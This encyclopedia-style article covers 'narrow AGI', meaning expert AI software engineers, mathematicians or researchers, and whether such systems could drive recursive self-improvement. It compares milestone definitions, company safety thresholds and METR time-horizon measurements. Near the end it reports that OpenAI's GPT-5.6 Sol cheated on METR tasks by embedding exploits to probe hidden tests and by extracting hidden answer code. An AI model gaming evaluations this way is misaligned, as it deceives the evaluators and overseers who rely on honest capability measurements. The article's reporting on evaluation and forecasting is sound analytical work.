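# Narrow AGI: forecasts of an AI software engineer, mathematician or AI researcher, and whether it would enable recursive self-improvement

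## What a narrow AGI is and how it could improve itself

A narrow AGI is an AI system that matches or beats skilled people across the whole of one field, or a few fields, but not all. The name joins two older terms. Narrow AI does one task or a family of related tasks, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to "perform any intellectual task that a human can", in the words of the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Interest in narrow AGI comes from the conjecture that an AI with full command of software engineering, mathematics or AI research might help to build its own successors, which would help more with theirs, long before any system could do every human job.

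### Between narrow AI and AGI

IBM credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term AGI in 2007, at the suggestion of the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and with distinguishing it from "narrow AI". Goertzel conceded in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that AGI has no broadly accepted precise definition. The most useful attempt to clarify the term measures depth and breadth separately. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes this 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which grades the performance of narrow and general systems on separate scales. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the thresholds: a "competent" system outperforms more than 50% of people, an "expert" one more than 90%, a "virtuoso" more than 99%, and a "superhuman" one everybody. For example,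 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is superhuman at Go but below competent at everything else.

On this scheme, a narrow AGI has at least expert depth and the breadth of an occupation. Go has fixed rules and a definite end, but an engineer often faces problems that nobody listed in advance, so the system has to be general within its field. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) calls this "limited domain generality", meaning that an agent can be general in some domains but not all.

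An AI software engineer would take a customer's vague complaint, find the cause in a large body of code, choose among possible repairs, and still be able to work with the repaired code a year later. By contrast, a tool that completes the line a programmer is typing is narrow AI. An AI mathematician would decide which questions are worth working on, invent the definitions it needs, and prove theorems. An AI researcher would form a hypothesis about how to train a better model, design an experiment that could refute it, and judge whether the result will hold at a larger scale. None of these systems would need to be competent in unrelated fields such as nursing or contract law.

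People use the phrase "narrow AGI" loosely, and much of the literature uses other names for the same thing. Anthony Aguirre's table of AI types in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) includes "partial" AGI, which does most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy. His tentative example is OpenAI's o3 model with suitable tools, at least for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. A LessWrong post, *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto AGI*, uses the term "artificial expert intelligence". Others just call it AGI. The investment firm Sequoia, in *2026: This is AGI*, declared that AGI had arrived and gave coding agents as the first example. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, applied the label to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using a definition that requires only effectiveness "within a specific domain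 and under close supervision". A system that needs close supervision has not taken over a field, so a system announced as AGI can fall short of a narrow AGI.

A narrow AGI also differs from "jagged intelligence", AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for systems that excel at some things and fail badly at others. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* reports that AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, leading chatbots told a man who had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away that he should walk. A narrow AGI can have such gaps outside its field, but not inside it. The same article reports that coding systems were still poor at understanding how each piece of code fits into a larger application, which is a large part of a software engineer's job.

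### Why these fields may come first

Code and mathematical proofs are unusual in that a machine can check them. An engineer can write tests that fail unless the code behaves as intended, and a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Either check can supply a verifiable reward, which is a training signal that a program computes without relying on human judgment.

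Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this signal in a simple cycle. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and a program marks them. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the method with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

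In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski explains the appeal of verifiable rewards by comparing the limits of different training methods. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. If it learns from people's ratings of its answers, the limit rises to how well they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A verifiable reward raises the limit further, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof that no human would have found.

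However, the check covers only what someone has specified. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems, each with a Lean certificate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the certificates did not settle whether all ten results proved what they claimed to prove. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its premises, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about. The gap between what is checked and what is wanted is wider in software, since code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. It is widest in AI research. A training run returns a score, but no program scores the decision to run that experiment rather than another. That decision depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments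 are worth pursuing and of interpreting their results. Verifiable rewards therefore help most in training an AI mathematician and least in training an AI researcher, the system that matters most to self-improvement.

People disagree about how far training on checkable problems carries over to other work. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports Sébastien Bubeck's view that OpenAI's training methods are general and that progress in other sciences should follow. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

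AI companies also have their own motive to automate software engineering. Their product is software, and "software is made out of code", as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 455* (2026). A company that automates its own engineers benefits immediately, in its next model, without having to find a customer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers are building an "automated researcher" to work on problems alone for long periods.

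### From Good's machine to seed AI

The idea that such a system would improve itself is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and all later ones to be the work of ultraintelligent machines.

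Good's definition requires superiority at every intellectual activity, but his inference uses only one of them, the design of machines. If the inference is sound, a narrow AGI that was superior at designing machines and mediocre at poetry would also start an intelligence explosion. Good's "unquestionably" is the weak part of the argument, because a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't settle how much better it will be, or whether the next improvement will be harder to find.

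Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", said in a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can quickly build new infrastructure by nanotechnology. This definition requires programming skill at the start, but not most of the other things people can do. A seed AI is still more than a coding tool. Yudkowsky thought that reaching more-than-human intelligence required a system able to model itself, and the LessWrong wiki's entry *Seed AI* classes a seed AI as an AGI from the start, though one that begins with minimal intelligence.

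A language model consists mostly of numbers set by a training process, so present-day AI does not fit the picture of a program editing its own source code. The "self" that improves is really a company, in which people and AI systems together write the training code, run the experiments and produce the next model. Recursive self-improvement here means a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* compares Good's idea to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in days by playing itself millions of times. AlphaGo Zero does not meet the second half of the definition, because it got better at Go, not at designing Go programs, and its learning method stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it. The same article quotes Clark's October 2025 description of a stage short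 of self-improving AI: "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

### What goes into AI progress

A faster loop has to act on something. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, separate three trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. And the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, or by as much as six on some estimates. Multiplied together, the lower figures give

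1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute": researchers can do each year what would otherwise have taken about ten times the hardware. They stress that every factor is uncertain, and that tenfold growth in effective compute need not mean tenfold growth in ability.

A narrow AGI in one of the three roles would first affect software progress, the gains in AI capability that come from better algorithms, data and training methods on the same amount of hardware. It would not build chip factories, so overall progress would speed up less than software progress. As a rough calculation, suppose AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, so that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 9 each year instead of 3. Total effective compute would then grow 33.75 times a year instead of 11.25. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compound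 growth, that is a speed-up of about 45% rather than 100%, because hardware and investment would keep growing at the same rates as before.

Software progress begins when a researcher suspects that a change to the training method will help. An engineer writes the code for it, and the laboratory trains small models with and without the change. This uses up experiment compute, the computing power the laboratory can spare for testing ideas. Someone then reads the results and decides whether the gain is real and whether to risk the change on an expensive model. The laboratory also needs data, which now includes large stocks of problems with automatic checkers. An AI software engineer would shorten the coding, but it would not speed up the training or improve the choice of ideas. An AI researcher would also improve the choice of ideas. An AI mathematician would contribute less directly, though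 its contribution may not be small. Optimisation is the branch of mathematics behind the training of neural networks, and The Decoder describes how Ernest Ryu, an OpenAI researcher, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation technique called Nesterov's method.

According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes that add up, rather than from a few breakthroughs. This favours the engineer, because trial and error may get further than people who credit progress to genius would expect, provided that there are enough computers to run the trials.

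### The four links

The full claim, that a narrow AGI would set off lasting self-improvement and lead to much more general AI, is a chain with four links:

1. The system arrives: an AI reaches expert level across the whole of software engineering, mathematics or AI research.
2. It speeds up AI research as a whole, and not just the part of the work that it does itself.
3. The speed-up feeds itself without levelling off. Better AI makes AI research faster, and the gain from each round is large enough to keep the next going.
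4. The gains spread beyond the starting fields, to work where nobody has a checker.

Steady progress that never hit a ceiling would count as lasting self-improvement, but an intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last. Even an explosion need not be a "singularity", since growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out.

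Breaking the claim into steps matters because each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole claim is true. As an illustration, someone who gives each of four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance (0.7 to the fourth power). A person can therefore find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely.

People disagree with different steps of the argument. Benson-Tilsen doubts that an AI researcher in the full sense is close. In his debate with Demski, he argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that humans do not yet have, and that good performance on familiar tasks is poor evidence that current systems can come up with them. Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at verifiable tasks, including coding, but denies that this shows progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need, such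 as generating varied ideas and recognising a dead end.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the last step of this argument. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* does not take the reported acceleration in mathematics and coding at face value, and argues that even if it were real, huge near-term effects on society would be doubtful. Hanson's analogy is a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to sell mathematical consulting to the world. It would not get rich, because demand is small and the skill does little for productivity in other trades. The underlying question is what intelligence consists of. If it is mostly a few general ways of learning, an AI that masters them in one field can use them in others, but if it is mostly a large collection of particular skills, someone has to develop each part of that collection separately.

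Demski answers this kind of doubt by arguing that AI does not have to advance in every area, as long as the abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion keep improving. He says systems with basic limitations could still take over much of the research, including the research that removes those limitations. On his view, self-improvement produces broad competence later, so lacking it at the start matters little. But if self-improvement levels off early, the remaining weaknesses will stay until people fix them.

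Later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. AI can speed up research by taking over some of the tasks before any system amounts to a narrow AGI. General ability can grow without self-improvement if companies work through one field after another. This is close to how Nathan Lambert describes progress so far in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He says researchers solve the domains they focus on, and generalisation to other domains happens sometimes and messily. Even widely capable AI may not be widely used at first. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* describes a camp that expects slow adoption and physical barriers to limit change even if recursive self-improvement occurs. Its members could accept all four links and still expect offices and hospitals to change at their usual speed.

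## How the milestones are defined

Whether an expert-level system has arrived depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave median dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding milestones: 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

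Some definitions describe a capability, such as doing all of a laboratory's coding, while others describe an effect, such as AI progress doubling in speed. Many leave out how much the system may cost, how fast it must work or whether people may help it, so two forecasters who disagree about a date may have different systems in mind.

### Coders and researchers

The first milestone in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human coder at the programming AI research requires, works faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. Each agent would finish coding tasks, on average, in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder needs. These tasks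 include building experiments, but not coming up with them or prioritizing them. The "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same requirements for number and speed, but does all of the best human researcher's job.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made the "automated coder" its main coding milestone, with a weaker efficiency requirement. In the short definition, an automated coder can "fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". The formal definition is less strict and requires only that the system, working alone on a present-day project with 5% of the project's computing power, be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. A mixed team of people and AI might still do much better than either alone. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* reports a later restatement of the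 milestone. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, even if losing the engineers would badly hurt its work.

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* identifies a problem with milestones based on jobs. As AI takes over part of a job, people spend their time on the parts it can't do, and the job description changes to match. An AI could then improve for years without ever appearing to do the whole job. Comparing the system with present-day work solves this problem.

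The AI Futures Project kept the name "superhuman AI researcher" but made the definition less demanding. The system must still automate AI research and development (R&D) completely. It must match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the project's top researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power, and it must also qualify as an automated coder. But it no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff, which on paper meant 900 times their labour. A date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

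A further milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", is an AI that exceeds the best human researcher on the project by twice as much as that researcher exceeds the median one. The AI Futures Project measures these gaps in standard deviations, so if the best researcher were three standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be nine above the median.

A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, not just AI research. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing power. This is close to full AGI and far more than a narrow AGI.

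Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") as systems that could independently handle the entire AI development cycle, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new AI. The definition specifies no speed or price, although Eth and Davidson argue that, soon after such systems exist, companies could run far more of them than there are leading human researchers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets a minimum speed for full automation, requiring the AI to advance the field without human help at least about as fast as human labour would.

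Other forecasters treat coding and research taste as a single skill. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its model therefore has no stage at which coding is automated but humans still choose the experiments.

### The companies' targets and thresholds

OpenAI has set itself two targets, a "research intern" and an "automated AI researcher". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work while people direct it, including work that a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, and reports that the company has reached this target. OpenAI doesn't say how often the system must succeed, or at what cost. The automated researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, which is the effort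 to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Fortune (2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a legitimate AI researcher" when he announced the targets in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, but none of these descriptions specifies how much supervision it may need.

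The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are more exact, because crossing one is supposed to trigger precautions. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a capability test and an effect test for AI R&D, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The capability test is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.

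For the effect test, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions. Automation, rather than extra staff or hardware, must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

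On the figures in Anthropic's example, AI must triple the speed of software progress to double the speed of progress overall. The example starts from a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3).

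An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined this test as compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic has since clarified that it means the rate of progress, and points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double that rate (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 policy also had a separate, lower threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work.

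The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. A separate level applies when the use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, but the framework gives no figure for how much. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five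 versions of its own between February and July 2026.

### Broader yardsticks

Definitions of AGI can include abilities that an AI software engineer, mathematician or AI researcher wouldn't need, but people often quote AGI forecasts as if they were forecasts of these systems. The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI. Its "weakly general AI" is a single system that can pass a fairly lenient Turing test (holding a conversation that judges take for a human's), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A system could be an excellent AI researcher and still not meet the second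 definition because it can't direct a robot to assemble the car.

Exams and games are easy to mark, but they are weak evidence of professional skill. Second Thoughts notes that GPT-4 passed the bar exam while lacking abilities a practising lawyer needs, such as memory and reliable extended reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

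Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. Redwood Research infers that such a system could automate AI R&D, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. A narrow AGI in AI research could automate only the first of these.

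| Milestone | Fields covered | Level of skill | Human help allowed | Speed and cost | Capability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland | Coding for AI research | Best coder in the company | People choose the experiments | 30 times as fast, 30 times as many; 5% of compute | Capability |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | Coding for AI research | Whole coding staff without AI | None in coding; people choose the experiments | Matches the staff's output; 5% of compute | Capability |
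| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project | All AI R&D | Top researcher on the project | None | 1% of compute, plus 5% for coding | Capability |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive work | Top human experts | None after three months' preparation | Any tenth of US remote jobs on half of US AI compute | Capability |
| ASARA, Eth and Davidson | All AI R&D | Enough to run the whole cycle | None | Not stated | Capability |
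| Research intern, OpenAI | Well-defined research tasks | Completes tasks of up to a few days | Human direction | Not stated | Capability |
| Automated AI researcher, OpenAI | Deep learning and alignment research | Not stated | Human supervision | Not stated | Capability |
| AI R&D threshold, first test, Anthropic | All AI R&D at the company | Entire research staff | None | Up to five times the staff's cost | Capability |
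| AI R&D threshold, second test, Anthropic | AI progress as a whole | None required | Any | Double the pace of progress | Effect |
| "High" self-improvement, OpenAI | Research engineering | Mid-career engineer | Any | An assistant for every researcher | Effect |
| "Critical" self-improvement, OpenAI | All AI R&D | Superhuman scientist, for the capability test | None for the capability test; any for the effect test | One fifth of the 2024 time, for the effect test | Either |
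| R&D automation, Google DeepMind | Work of any AI research team at Google | The team | None | Roughly comparable cost | Capability |
| R&D acceleration, Google DeepMind | AI progress as a whole | None required | Any | "Substantial" acceleration | Effect |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Four set tests | Varies by test | None | Limited practice time on the game | Capability |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | Four set tests, one with a robot | Varies by test | None | Not a main condition | Capability |
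| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | All mainly non-physical occupations | Above the 90th percentile of professionals | Not stated | Not stated | Capability |

### A good coder that picks bad experiments

A model could write all of a laboratory's code as well as its best engineers do, about 100 times as fast, on 5% of the laboratory's computing power, and still have poor research taste. Working alone, it would spend weeks of expensive computing time on ideas that an experienced scientist would dismiss in a minute, so the laboratory's scientists would continue to choose the experiments.

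This model is an automated coder and, with enough copies, a superhuman coder. If it worked only at the pace of the human staff, it would still be an automated coder but not a superhuman one. It probably qualifies as OpenAI's research intern, because someone else defines the tasks. It isn't a superhuman AI researcher or an ASARA, and it fails the capability tests of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since it can replace the engineers but not the scientists. It also falls short of TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. The Metaculus tests involve other skills, so its coding ability doesn't determine whether it would pass them.

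Whether an AI meets a milestone defined by its effect on research depends on the laboratory using it. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI help yields as much software progress as five weeks without it, with no significant increase in computing power. They estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold but have a multiplier of only about 5, because running experiments and choosing the next ones would take nearly as long as before.

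On the growth rates in Anthropic's example, a multiplier of 5 would raise a year's gain in effective compute from 9-fold to 3 × 3⁵ = 729-fold. That is three ordinary years of progress in one, which would meet Anthropic's effect test but not the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. But if coding takes up half the time of a typical project and the other work doesn't speed up, even instant coding would only double the speed of software progress. The year's gain would then be 3 × 3² = 27-fold, or one and a half ordinary years, and the same model would fail Anthropic's test.

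### How capability and effect come apart

An effect can come first because people cover for the AI's weaknesses. For example, a laboratory can speed up greatly when a model does most of the work and scientists make the hardest decisions. Anthropic was close to this position in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, while Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention.

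The size of the gap depends on how hard the missing skills are to acquire. Training research taste, for example, may require much more computing power or new scientific ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one. Otherwise, they estimate that human researchers working without AI would need a median of four years to get from one to the other, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. In their simulation, AI help shortens the median wait to about four months. The wait would be longer if AI sped up research less, and at a constant speedup of 1.5 times, four years of work would still take two years and eight months.

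A capability can also arrive before its effect. A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at five times their cost would pass the capability test, but replacing the staff with it would not speed up research. Research would speed up only once the model became cheaper or faster and the laboratory had enough compute for experiments to use the extra labour.

Any effect also takes time to appear, because benchmark scores rise only after the company has done the research and trained the model. A safety rule that depends on a clear trend may therefore take effect too late. This gives Anthropic good reason to count expected as well as observed acceleration, although the threshold then depends partly on forecasts. The company judges the two tests separately. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model's ability with that of the company's researchers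 and engineers, and its contribution to acceleration with existing trends.

### What only insiders can judge

Anyone can check whether a system has passed a published exam, but few people outside an AI company can tell whether the company has an automated coder, because the test depends on how productive its engineers would be without AI and how much computing power the AI replacing them uses. The progress multiplier is even harder to check. It compares a laboratory's progress with the progress it would make without AI help, which even insiders have to estimate.

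Outsiders often rely on the share of code that AI writes, which companies are willing to publish. Redwood Research considers this a poor measure because it isn't clearly related to useful output. It cites the period around Claude Sonnet 4.5, when AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic committed but employees reported working only 20–40% faster. Redwood Research expects that AI company employees could tell fairly easily whether AI can do all of their R&D. The public might find out later, especially if a company uses its best model only internally.

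More useful figures would include how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments and what share of model improvements began as an AI's idea. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds no systematic reporting of either by the leading laboratories. Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but they can't always share it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that METR could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them. Anthropic told investors that month that it had met the effect test on the basis of such expectations, but it did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

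## The AI software engineer

A coding agent is the nearest thing today to an AI software engineer. It is a language model with tools that let it search files, edit them and run programs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best-known examples. A program called a scaffold connects the model to its tools, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or text.

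Suppose a customer complains that an online shop charged her twice. The agent searches the repository, the project's store of code, for the functions that handle payments. It reads them, plans a fix, edits the files and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold passes the error message back to the model, which changes the fix and tries again. Long tasks depend heavily on this ability to recover. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the progress of models up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

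Developers train these agents largely on tasks that tests can grade. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the resulting gains came largely without bigger training runs. But grading by tests does not reward an agent for asking a customer to clarify a request.

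Codex and Claude Code can work alone for an hour or more, according to Scientific American. The magazine's writer typed a request into his phone during a walk and had a working website before he got home. Professional projects still need people to set the goals and decide which changes are improvements.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because models soon master them and scores on the next benchmark aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

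METR first collects tasks. Its original set combined 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, a larger collection of longer ones, and a few research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the harder tasks, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR recorded an average human time of 23 hours 37 minutes.

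To get the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

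P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about four hours on a chart reproduced in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, b equals 1, and the curve predicts 94% success on a one-hour task, 29% on a 40-hour task, and 99% on a task of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

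A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

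### From one hour to a working week

Estimates of the 50% horizon rose from one hour to at least 16 hours in little more than a year.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
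| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first four estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-tested older models on a larger set of tasks in January. They predate March, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14 and a half hours to about 12.

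How fast the horizon appears to grow depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks. In the January analysis, it had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made progress look faster.

The newest models are the hardest to measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) writes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for the model is 13 times the lower end. At one doubling every 89 days, that range covers about 11 months of progress. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the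 others. Only five tasks in the set are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure in June 2026. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR told readers not to treat any of the three figures as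 a robust measurement.

METR isn't fully independent of the companies it assesses. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that METR accepts free computing credits, though not money, from the major AI companies. But in this case METR published an unflattering result and declined to choose the highest number.

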